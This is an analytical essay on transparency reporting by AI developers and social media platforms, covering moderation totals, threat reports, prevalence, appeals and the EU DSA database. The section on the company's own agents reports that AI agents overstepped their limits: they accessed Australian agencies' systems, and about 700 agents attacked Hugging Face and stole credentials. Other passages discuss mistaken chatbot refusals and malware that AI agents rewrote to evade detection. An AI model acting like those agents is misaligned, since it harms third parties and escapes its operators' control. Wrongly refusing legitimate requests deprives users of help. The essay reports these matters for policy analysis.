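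The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's complaints form in September 2025. Its researchers opened an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They then reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that only one report got a response. The test was small and used a single account, but it gives some evidence of whether complaints get a response, which a total of complaints received does not show.

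OpenAI's reports also give few error rates. The section on accuracy and possible error in its 2024 report says that a new version of its moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how well a classifier finds violations without flagging innocent material. A 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.20 to 0.28, so the percentage alone does not show how good the new model is. Even the score itself would not show how many decisions about real users were wrong. OpenAI also reported that trained staff usually review violations that lead to account closure and that a person reviews each appeal, but the text gives no error rate for those reviews.

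Ordinary refusals don't appear to be in these reports. The 2024 text lists the actions OpenAI may take, such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results and removing GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) from its public store. These actions apply to users, things they made or shared, and web pages, but not to requests that ChatGPT refused. The 2025 cover letter doesn't mention refusals either.

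Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explicitly separates the training that leads Claude to turn down harmful requests from the moderation it reports. Anthropic calls this training "safety-by-design" and presents it as an addition to that moderation. The moderation figures cover its detection systems and the web addresses that its search provider blocks on Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic also remarks that the Commission's format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

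Classifiers are hard to place in this scheme. Anthropic names prompt classifiers among the design protections but also describes classifiers as the basis of its enforcement, so it is unclear whether a blocked prompt such as the spyware request would count as moderation, design or neither. There is much less doubt about the model's own refusals, and an EU regulator who wanted to know how often Claude or ChatGPT refuses would probably have to ask the companies.

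### Threat reports as selected cases

Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe particular people or groups they have caught misusing their models. These are far more detailed than the totals. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the entry on a group it calls GTG-20006 is more than a thousand words long. Anthropic connects the group with Russian espionage and considers its findings consistent with public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

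The entry describes more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It explains how the group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that could infect their phones and computers. It also describes what AI did at each stage of the operation. For example, when security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer recognised. The entry names the malicious programs, which helps other companies search for them on their own systems.

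The entry has much less detail about Anthropic's own enforcement than about the hackers. The company says that it disrupted the activity, but the entry doesn't give the number of accounts, the date of detection or how long the group had been using Claude by then. It also doesn't describe any request that Claude refused. Readers therefore learn little about how well Anthropic's safeguards worked against the group.

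Outsiders can check some of the claims. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so two companies with different evidence have described the same technique. Outsiders have less support for the figure of 11.4 million bans.

OpenAI's threat reports are similar. Its August 2026 account of the Russian influence campaign has sections on the actor, its use of AI, its other activity and its impact. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had probably reached fairly small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how fraudsters choose their victims. One investment scam often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. Details like these can help potential victims recognise a scammer's approach in a way that a count of banned scammers cannot.

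Threat reports are also one of the few places where individual refusals become public. OpenAI disclosed the refusal concerning Japan's prime minister, which Bloomberg Government covered, in an update on malicious uses. A threat report would be unlikely to include a refusal that kept a nurse from getting information about a drug overdose.

According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025), OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing, and October 2025. That number can't be compared with a count of banned accounts, because a network may consist of a few accounts or many. It also doesn't show how many networks OpenAI found but chose not to write about.

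Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has identified and "aren't typical misuse". They come from seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Counting them by area would show what Anthropic considered worth describing, but not which kinds of misuse are most common.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

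Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from among those it banned for hacking because it had enough information to analyse their techniques. That choice probably affected the results, since an account closed after its first request for malware leaves much less to analyse than one that stays active for weeks. Even the least skilled hackers in the study used about 16 different techniques on average, and it would be surprising if the same were true of everyone Anthropic bans for hacking.

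The rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret. Hackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic concludes, but the company may also have become better at recording complex attacks, or quicker to ban beginners before they left enough evidence to study. If Anthropic published the number of hacking bans in each six-month period and the share with enough detail to analyze, readers could judge how much the selection of cases had changed.

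### When the company's own agents misbehave

OpenAI also discloses cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, did something they shouldn't have. It had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models accessed the systems of four Australian agencies in June 2026. In late September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had named the agencies, apologised and set up a local taskforce on the risks of AI to cybersecurity.

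Incident lists of this kind are different from enforcement records, though the two are easy to confuse. A ban is a decision OpenAI makes about a user under its policies, and the user can appeal it. In the Australian case there was no user to ban and no decision to appeal, because OpenAI's own controls had failed. A company could apply its usage policy to customers very carefully and still lose control of its agents, or it could have well-behaved agents and ban thousands of customers by mistake. Adding incidents and bans into one total would hide both problems.

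Incidents can also go unrecorded because nobody notices them, whereas OpenAI's systems carry out account bans and can record them at once. The developer may not be the first to notice an incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, describes an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

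## What social media transparency reports have shown

Social media companies have published aggregate reports for much longer than AI developers have, so researchers have had time to compare the reports with one another and with what the companies promised.

### From government requests to compulsory reports

In April 2010 Google began publishing the number of requests it received from government agencies in each country to remove content or hand over user data. The first figures covered July to December 2009. In *Greater transparency around government* (2010), Google said it hoped that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". It also published the number of removal requests it had turned down, but said it could not yet do the same for user data requests in a useful way.

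Google's figures showed more about governments than about Google itself. Twitter began publishing similar figures in 2012, and many more companies did so after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. For years, most of them published little about their own moderation, which was a large omission. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

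In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles to fill this gap, and a broader coalition expanded them in 2021. The Principles ask companies for numbers, notice and appeal:

- Numbers: how many posts and accounts the company acted against, how many users appealed and how many won, and how many decisions the company reversed without an appeal. Companies should break these down by country and by the rule broken, ideally every quarter and in a format that software can read.
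- Notice: each affected user should learn which clause they broke, how the company detected it and whether a government was involved.
- Appeal: someone who took no part in the original decision should review it, consider any new information from the user and explain the result.

Anthropic's half-yearly totals would satisfy only part of the first request, because they are not broken down by country or rule. The Principles apply less clearly to refusals, because they cover enforcement against a user's content or account, and refusing a prompt is only arguably enforcement against either.

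Twelve large companies endorsed the Principles, which remained voluntary. Germany required some reports under its network enforcement law, and the EU's Digital Services Act then required them across the bloc. Online services must report at least once a year, and very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year. Since July 2025, the EU has also required a common template.

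### Removals and prevalence

Most reports emphasise the number of posts removed. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, audited nine companies' reports up to 2023 and called such figures "numerators without denominators". Its *Platform Transparency Reports* gives the example of 750,000 pieces of organised hate content that Facebook acted against in one quarter, out of an unknown total.

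Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. To estimate it, Facebook has reviewers label a sample of the content people saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that hate speech is far worse if it is seen a million times in ten minutes than if it is seen ten times in half an hour.

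Suppose a platform has a billion views a month. In January users post 10,000 items that break the rules. The company removes 9,000 before anyone sees them, and the other 1,000 get 500,000 views, so prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking items, is 0.05%. In February users post 30,000 such items. The company removes 18,000 before anyone sees them, and the other 12,000 get 6 million views. Prevalence has risen twelvefold to 0.6%, even though the doubling in removals looks like progress.

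The proactive rate would not reveal the problem either. It is the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it, and here it would be 100% in both months. Facebook (2021) reported a rate above 97% but conceded that the figure leaves out whatever the company misses. Prevalence is estimated from a sample of views, so it includes harmful content that people see for any of the four reasons Facebook (2019) listed: the company finds it too late, takes time to review it, wrongly leaves it up after review, or never finds it.

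In 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, loosened its hate speech rules and began relying more on user reports for less serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Facebook acted on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018, and that spam removals halved. Those counts alone could mean better behaviour or weaker enforcement, which is why the separate prevalence figures mattered. They showed small rises in bullying and violent content and little change in most other categories.

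A company measures prevalence against its own rules, so once Meta allowed certain posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, those posts stopped counting as violations, however many people saw them. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported CCDH's finding that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) described a steep rise in violent threats against members of Congress. Both findings are consistent with Meta's mostly steady averages, because a surge of abuse aimed at a few hundred politicians would barely change a percentage of all views on Facebook.

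A change in measurement can also change reported prevalence. Violent and graphic content accounted for 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views at the end of 2024 and about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise to more sharing of such content and to the company's efforts to reduce wrongful removals. By the third quarter the figure was 0.19–0.20%, an increase that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed mainly to changes in how the company trained its reviewers.

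The figure then dropped to 0.15–0.16% after Meta adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It rose again to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to "real world events" in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Reported exposure to violent content had therefore tripled in eighteen months, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from extra violence and how much from stricter labelling. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make comparisons with earlier years harder still.

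### Prevalence for a chatbot

The chatbot equivalent would be the share of delivered responses that break the developer's policy, estimated by random sampling of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. Facebook's four reasons also apply to chatbots, and a count of blocked requests would not account for any of them.

Audience size matters less for chatbots, because most answers have one reader. It can still matter when someone shares an answer outside the chat. If a million people read a fake news article that a chatbot wrote, it would still count as one response in the developer's sample.

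A low prevalence would not by itself show that a chatbot worked well, since one that refused everything would score zero. The developer would also need to sample refusals and report how many were mistaken. Meta publishes a similar figure for removals, enforcement precision, which is the percentage that were correct. Meta put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

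Suppose 0.03% of a chatbot's responses break the policy, 2% are refusals, and 9% of those refusals are false. False refusals would then make up 0.18% of responses, six times the share that break the policy. They wouldn't necessarily do six times the damage, because both figures count every case equally. An answer that helped someone make a nerve agent would count the same as one containing a forbidden joke.

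In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake. Meta also reported these mistakes as a share of all content produced, less than one in a thousand pieces, which makes them look far rarer. But users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, so even a rate well below one in a thousand could mean tens of millions of wrongful removals.

### Reports measured against the Santa Clara Principles

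Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, checked 13 reports from ten large technology companies against the numbers that the Principles request and found that none complied fully. They started with the latest reports available in November 2021 and later added newer ones.

The reports gave the most information about government requests. All except Twitch's gave the number of requests by country, though Amazon's covered only requests for user data. Companies disclosed much less about their own decisions. Only Snapchat gave complete totals of the posts and accounts it had acted against. Eight of the 13 reports omitted the number of users who had appealed, and none gave the number of user complaints that came from bots.

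Apple has endorsed the Principles, but its report had no figures for content it removed without a government or legal request. Only Twitch's report mentioned cases that the company itself had referred to the police, so AI developers have few precedents for reporting their own referrals.

Urman and Makhortykh suspected that companies used voluntary reports partly to manage their image. Their method let them identify missing figures but not test whether the published ones were accurate. They found no reports from several large non-US services, including WeChat and Telegram, and hoped that the Digital Services Act would make reports mandatory and standardised.

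### The first reports on the EU template

The first reports to use the common template covered July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) said that people could now "easily compare" the volume of decisions on different platforms.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked whether the reports of eight platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) followed the European Commission's instructions on matters such as user numbers, automation and responses to complaints. They also compared the reports with 630 million entries the platforms had sent to the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. All eight platforms had problems on both checks.

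Some of the errors were trivial, such as using the wrong code for Greece. Others changed what a field meant.

| Field | How platforms filled it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of automated moderation, by language | Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Pinterest reported neither. |
| Grounds for actions on the company's own initiative | Facebook and Instagram reported some actions on grounds of illegality. LinkedIn and Pinterest put content that broke both the law and their terms under their terms. Snapchat and TikTok said that all such actions rested on their terms. |
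| Monthly users, by country | YouTube gave a link to a PDF. Its figure for the Netherlands was 47 million, in a country of 18 million people. |
| Moderators, by language | X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had in total. |

The accuracy figures are especially hard to use. YouTube reported a recall, the share of all violating content that a system catches, of 0.0015 for users' videos and other content and 0.9996 for advertisements. It probably calculated the two figures differently, since taken literally they would mean that its system catches 15 of every 10,000 violations by users and nearly every violation by advertisers.

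Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, rounded to two decimal places, but a recall of only 52%. Both figures can be right when few posts break the rules. If 100 posts in a million are violations, a system that catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two other posts makes 50 errors, so it is 99.995% accurate despite missing nearly half the violations. An AI developer whose filter mostly processes acceptable requests could publish an equally impressive and uninformative accuracy figure.

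Volumes are also hard to compare. Pinterest reported taking 184 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, more than Facebook's 172 million, although Facebook has about three times as many EU users. Pinterest may have more violations, stricter enforcement or a different way of counting, and readers can't tell which from the template.

Even a single company's figures can differ between its report and the database. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contained only 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that followed outside complaints of illegal content, while the database contained almost 1.8 million. Trujillo and colleagues could not determine what caused the differences or which source was more accurate. They recommended clearer definitions, especially of automated moderation, and software that checks each report before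 publication.

OpenAI creates a similar problem by listing warnings as suspensions on the same template. A standard form gives every company a field for suspensions, but the companies still have to agree on what a suspension is.

### Appeals and reversals

The most widely quoted EU figures concern appeals. The European Commission says that users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

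The reversal of tens of millions of decisions is good evidence that appeals are worth having. It is less clear how many of those reversals the Act caused. Pinterest, Reddit and YouTube were already reporting appeals in 2021, so some reversals would have happened without it. Electron Libre interprets the same data as a sign that automated moderation has become stricter under the Act. More wrongful removals would produce more reversals, but so would an easier appeals process, and the total does not show which is responsible.

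The 30% also covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole. People with good grounds are presumably more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 90 of the removals are mistakes, which matches the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook. If 60 of the wronged users appeal, along with 90 users whose posts were correctly removed, a perfect reviewer would reverse 60 of 150 decisions, or 40%, although only 9% of all removals were mistakes. The appeal figures would also leave out the other 30 mistakes.

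Reversal rates also differ widely between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analysed the template data for the second half of 2025 and found that very large platforms had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes for them.

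YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it removes content carefully, that it receives many hopeless appeals or that it is reluctant to admit mistakes. It imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months. This suggests that hopeless appeals are at least part of the explanation, although YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded.

Users can take a dispute to an independent body, though few do. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the half-year. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. In the previous half-year, by the Commission's count, users won 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Both samples are very small and unrepresentative. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that these bodies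 can also hear complaints about content a platform left online, so the figures don't measure only excessive removal.

### Evidence that the reports changed anything

Google's hope that publication would reduce censorship is hard to test. The number of items that Facebook and Instagram restricted under local laws fell from 148 million in the first half of 2024 to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025. But most of the restrictions came from automated blocking in Indonesia, largely of gambling content, and nothing in Meta's reports suggests that publishing the totals caused the fall. Urman and Makhortykh cite earlier research suggesting that governments may even learn from the reports how to obtain data from companies.

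Journalists have used the reports to challenge what companies say about themselves. In May 2025 Meta emphasised that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget used the same reports to write about the rise in violent content and harassment, and pointed out that Meta had not explained how it calculated the halving. Meta later began to publish enforcement precision, as it had promised, but only as a global figure, which cannot confirm the US claim. Meta mentions no reversal of the policy changes in its 2026 reports.

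There is little sign that figures in transparency reports have led to regulatory cases. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) lists the European Commission's proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta. The case against X includes transparency failings, notably over researchers' access to data, while the others concern issues such as risk assessment and addictive design. As the paper describes them, none of these cases began with a figure in a transparency report.

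The clearest change is in whether and how often platforms publish reports. ADL found that X, which changed owners in October 2022, had published no full report for any period after 2021. X did file one under the EU rules for the second half of 2025, and Trujillo and colleagues judged it much more detailed and consistent than X's entries in the database. The legal duty is the obvious explanation. In 2026, Meta cut its own enforcement reports from four a year to two.

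Urman and Makhortykh suggest that transparency reports can build users' trust, but they did not measure trust. Most users probably never see a report. ADL needed 11 clicks to reach Instagram's report from the mobile app.

Defenders of the reports can reply that ordinary users were never the main readers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre commentary *Transparency reports are one of the best ways for companies* (2020) presents them partly as a useful tool for civil society groups resisting government abuse. Those groups, like regulators and journalists, can use a report even if hardly anyone else reads it. This is a fair answer to the complaint about readership, and it suggests that surveys of users may be the wrong place to look for an effect.

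Specialists need figures they can check, which sets a higher standard for the data. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) includes verifiability among the things that make a telecoms company's report effective. Social media reports mostly cannot be verified. ADL rated YouTube's report partly verifiable because researchers can collect public data through YouTube's API. But researchers would have to be collecting videos in real time to notice what YouTube removed, and they still could not check how many of those removals began with a user's complaint.

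## Public records of individual moderation decisions

Readers can check a published total against the individual decisions behind it if those decisions are also public. Since September 2023, the EU has required the largest online platforms to send it a record of each moderation decision, and it publishes these records in the DSA Transparency Database. Researchers have compared the records with the platforms' other disclosures, and their results give some idea of what an itemised log of AI refusals could achieve.

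### The EU's Transparency Database

Under the Digital Services Act, any service that stores material for its users must give them a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only online platforms must also send their statements to the database. Online platforms are services that spread users' material to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A web host, for example, doesn't have to file its statements. Private chats aren't spread to the public either, which is one reason to doubt that the filing duty covers chatbots.

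Smaller platforms joined in February 2024. The European Commission recently counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* page lists the fields of a statement and gives programmers a sample entry. The case is invented, and unusually severe:

| Field | Value in the sample entry |
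|---|---|
| Restrictions | Access to the content disabled, payments to the user ended, service fully suspended, business account suspended |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms, and also illegal |
| Category | Cyber violence against women |
| Content | Video, audio and synthetic media, in English, dated 8 August 2023 |
| Start and territory | 8 August 2023, in Germany, Portugal and Spain |
| Source | Notice from a trusted flagger |
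| Automation | Not detected automatically, decision partly automated |
| Facts relied on | Placeholder text |
| Platform's identifier | TK421 |

A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national regulator has recognised for its expertise in illegal content. A reader could therefore tell that an outside organisation had reported a video, at least partly AI-generated, as abuse of women, and that the platform acted on the day the user posted it. The reader would learn whom the video showed or what happened in it only if the platform included those details in the free text. The platform can use up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts it relied on and up to 2,000 to explain why the content broke its rules.

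Platforms must keep personal data out of all these fields. The database also omits the content itself and the user's options for appeal, which appear only in the statement sent to the user. Researchers who want to see the content must request it under a separate part of the Act.

Anyone can search the last six months of statements by keyword, platform, date or any other field, and export the first 1,000 results. A dashboard charts the totals for people with no technical training. Programmers can query the statements through a research interface or download large daily files. The full set was 4.1 terabytes in October 2024, according to the documentation for *dsa-tdb*, the European Commission's software package for analysing the statements.

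The Commission's FAQ says these files stay online for 18 months, but its *Explore Data Overview* page says five years. Downloading the files early is safer for researchers who want to study old decisions.

### Reasons in real entries

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked its grades. In 18 of them, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or the category, or described the review process.

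The best entry concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two permissions it did not use. The entry named both permissions, so the developer could dispute the reason and anyone with a copy of the extension could check it.

Other entries were much worse. In one, the platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another entry listed five possible reasons, and its keyword suggested that the content was not in German, although the entry gave the language as German. In a third, the platform admitted that its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through.

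The sample is tiny, and 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day, so the share of 18 in 25 may not hold for the rest of the database. But the examples show that people can fill in a required field without giving useful information. An AI developer could give "violates our usage policy" as the reason for every refusal, and the user who asked for phone spyware would still not know which part of the request had triggered the filter.

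### The first 100 days, checked against the platforms' own reports

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024. These made up less than a quarter of the database, because Google Shopping alone had submitted more than a billion. TikTok submitted 184.8 million of the 353.12 million, X 466,400 and LinkedIn 38,000. An average over the whole database would therefore mostly reflect Google Shopping's decisions, and one over the eight platforms would mostly reflect TikTok's.

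The researchers then compared each platform's entries with its latest transparency report. Several reports covered periods that ended soon after the database opened, so the comparison works better for proportions than for totals. The largest differences concerned automation.

| Platform | In its own report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94% of removals automatic | 99% of decisions partly automated, none fully |
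| Instagram | 98% of removals automatic | 93% of decisions partly automated, none fully |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, leaving out advertisements | 95% automatic |
| X | 37% of actions on content and 74% of actions on accounts automatic | None automatic |

The figures for Facebook and Instagram could be a matter of interpretation. Meta uses human reviewers to check how accurate its systems are, and may therefore count the decisions as partly human. Trujillo and colleagues disagreed, arguing that no person takes part in the decision itself. TikTok's two figures are harder to reconcile, although its report covered only September 2023.

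X was the most inconsistent of the eight. Its report listed about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, nearly all of them against accounts and mostly for spam and manipulation. The database had fewer than a quarter as many entries from X for the whole 100 days. X classified 99.8% of these as synthetic media, meaning content such as AI-generated images. It also recorded that people had found and judged every item without any software, on the day it appeared. Moderators are very unlikely to have done this by hand for nearly half a million items.

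X may have filed only its decisions about illegal content. It gave illegality as the ground for every entry, while almost all entries from the other platforms cited the platforms' own terms. This would explain the missing spam accounts, but not the synthetic media or the lack of automation. X's own transparency report, by contrast, was perhaps the most comprehensive of the eight. A reader could therefore have thought X the least open platform in the group from the database alone, or the most open from its report alone.

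The problem continued in the second half of 2025. In their later study of the EU's reporting template, Trujillo and colleagues found that X had submitted about 218,000 entries for that period, again marking almost all of them as synthetic media and as decisions made without automation. X submitted nothing on 52 days. Its report for the same months listed 388,095 actions that followed formal notices of illegal content, but the database had no corresponding entries.

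Some inconsistencies had innocent causes. Snapchat attributed a few hundred early decisions to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one, because it ran an internal programme with the same name. An anomaly in YouTube's records is more puzzling. On 5 October 2023 YouTube recorded 732,400 decisions, compared with 112,800 on a typical day, and nearly all the extra ones concerned advertisements that it had supposedly disabled without automation.

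The form also had no option for decisions about accounts, so platforms entered "other" and typed their own labels. A single date field held either the day a user posted something or the day the user opened an account. If a platform closed a ten-year-old account over a post made that day, the entry could make it look as if the platform had taken ten years to act. A log of AI refusals would have similar problems if it used one field for messages, conversations and accounts.

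Platforms also left the optional fields mostly blank. None of the eight recorded the language of the content or a cut in payments, although YouTube is well known for withdrawing advertising income from videos.

### Instagram's account terminations

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) tested Instagram's data in more depth, including by comparing the number of accounts that Instagram reported terminating with the number in the database.

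| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

They also found a gap of 9.4 million for the first report, but the database had barely opened by the end of that reporting period, so the gap is not evidence of a reporting failure.

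In the fourth period, the database had 5.3 million more terminations than Instagram's report, so missing uploads alone cannot explain the differences between the two. A change in what Instagram counted could explain the reversal. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the company used the term "account terminations" in its reports but "account restrictions" in the database. A restriction could include a temporary suspension.

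In its 2024 risk assessment, Instagram acknowledged that it had generated some of its database submissions afterwards from logging systems instead of taking them directly from its moderation process. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, noted that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the reports with the database. Outsiders had therefore found a real weakness by comparing two public numbers, though they still could not tell which was right.

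The study also found that the number of posts and other items Instagram removed fell from 76.3 million in its first report to 6.8 million in its fourth, and Instagram did not explain why. A spam category appeared in the second report with 29.6 million removals and shrank by more than 80% in the third. An AI developer's record would be just as hard to follow if the developer renamed or split its refusal categories every six months.

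### The 2024 European Parliament election

The database should also show whether platforms change their behaviour at important moments. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change around the June 2024 European Parliament election. They collected 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms for March to October. For each platform, they plotted the number of decisions per day and the average age of the content, then compared a few unusual spikes with the days around them.

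The researchers found no general shift in moderation before, during or after the election. They examined five spikes closely and could confidently link only one to the election. That spike occurred on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments containing election misinformation that users had posted in July. The researchers could make the link because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections.

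Other platforms' entries were too vague for this. TikTok suspended many accounts on 10 May for falling outside the scope of its service. YouTube disabled many advertisements on 21 July for "other restricted businesses", a group that can include sellers of government documents. Either spike might have been related to the election.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the study and examined the platforms' risk assessments. In these, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most election measures, and TikTok described new automatic ones. The entries showed no clear trace of these measures. The measures may have changed few decisions, or the categories may have been too broad to reveal the change. Some measures, such as directing users to official voting information, would not produce an entry.

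The study also found simple errors. More than 12,000 of the entries TikTok submitted on 10 May had a decision date earlier than the content's publication date. A basic check on the dates would have rejected them all. They made up about 0.1% of TikTok's entries that day, but the share could be much higher for a researcher who filtered the data for a narrow subject.

### Categories and platform rules

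Platforms often chose the vague category "scope of platform service", which covered everything from age limits to nudity. Its average share across the eight platforms barely changed, from 42.7% in the database's first 100 days to 41.0% in the last 100 days that Shahi and colleagues examined. Platforms probably chose it because they prefer to say as little as they can.

In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) suggest that platforms use the catch-all category so often partly because of the form itself. They had GPT-4.1 match each passage in 447 policy documents from 31 large services with the database's 17 categories. Of the 6,225 matches, 1,330 were to the current catch-all, which covers other breaches of a platform's terms. This was more than for any other category, even though the model, unlike a platform, had no legal risk to avoid and no work to save.

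The model was not very accurate, though. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand and agreed with only about 30% of the model's matches to specific categories and 12% of its matches to the catch-all. The form itself provides better evidence, because its catch-all category has keywords for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with the categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Anything that breaches a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, so a platform can often choose the vaguer of two correct descriptions, which is safer.

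The categories also fit some services badly. The model matched only two of the 14 specific categories to Wikipedia's policies. A log that used one list of categories for a general chatbot, a coding tool and an image generator could have a similar problem.

This study linked the database's categories to written rules, but did not identify the rule behind any particular decision. Ranucci and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to do that, in which Eßer and Spanakis matched 100 TikTok statements with clauses in TikTok's terms. They found that both the statements and the clauses were often very broad. A precise log is therefore of limited use if the policy behind it is vague.

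Ranucci and colleagues also cite an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that more than 99.8% of statements are based on a platform's terms, close to the European Commission's later figure of 99%. They treat the estimate as the share of statements in the catch-all category, but ground and category are separate fields, and the catch-all category's share was far lower.

### Errors that comparison cannot find

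The researchers could find an error when two records disagreed or an entry contradicted itself, but Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect a decision that a platform had left out of both its report and the database.

A false entry can also be consistent. Brandes invented a record of a dispute over how to label a piece of text, then rewrote it to hide a dissenting vote and make the decision look unanimous. All four of his automated checks accepted the altered version. Only a comparison with a record that the decision-maker had not written could have revealed the change.

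Nor can anyone use the database alone to judge whether a platform decided correctly, because it omits the content.

### Wikipedia, Reddit and Lumen

Wikipedia publishes a log of every ordinary page deletion and user block. When an administrator deletes a page, the software records the administrator's name, the time and the title. The administrator adds a reason, usually by citing one of the site's published deletion criteria. Ordinary readers can no longer see the page, but administrators can read and restore it, and anyone can ask for a review. If editors discussed the deletion first, the discussion usually stays public.

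In *What Wikipedia Deletes* (2011), Andrew West and Insup Lee used a year of the public deletion log to study edits that administrators had removed from page histories because of legal or privacy risks. They found that copyright was the most troublesome problem they studied. They also used brute-force methods to learn about removals that Wikipedia handles privately and leaves out of the log. They could do this because Wikipedia publishes a lot of other information about its pages, which they could compare with the log.

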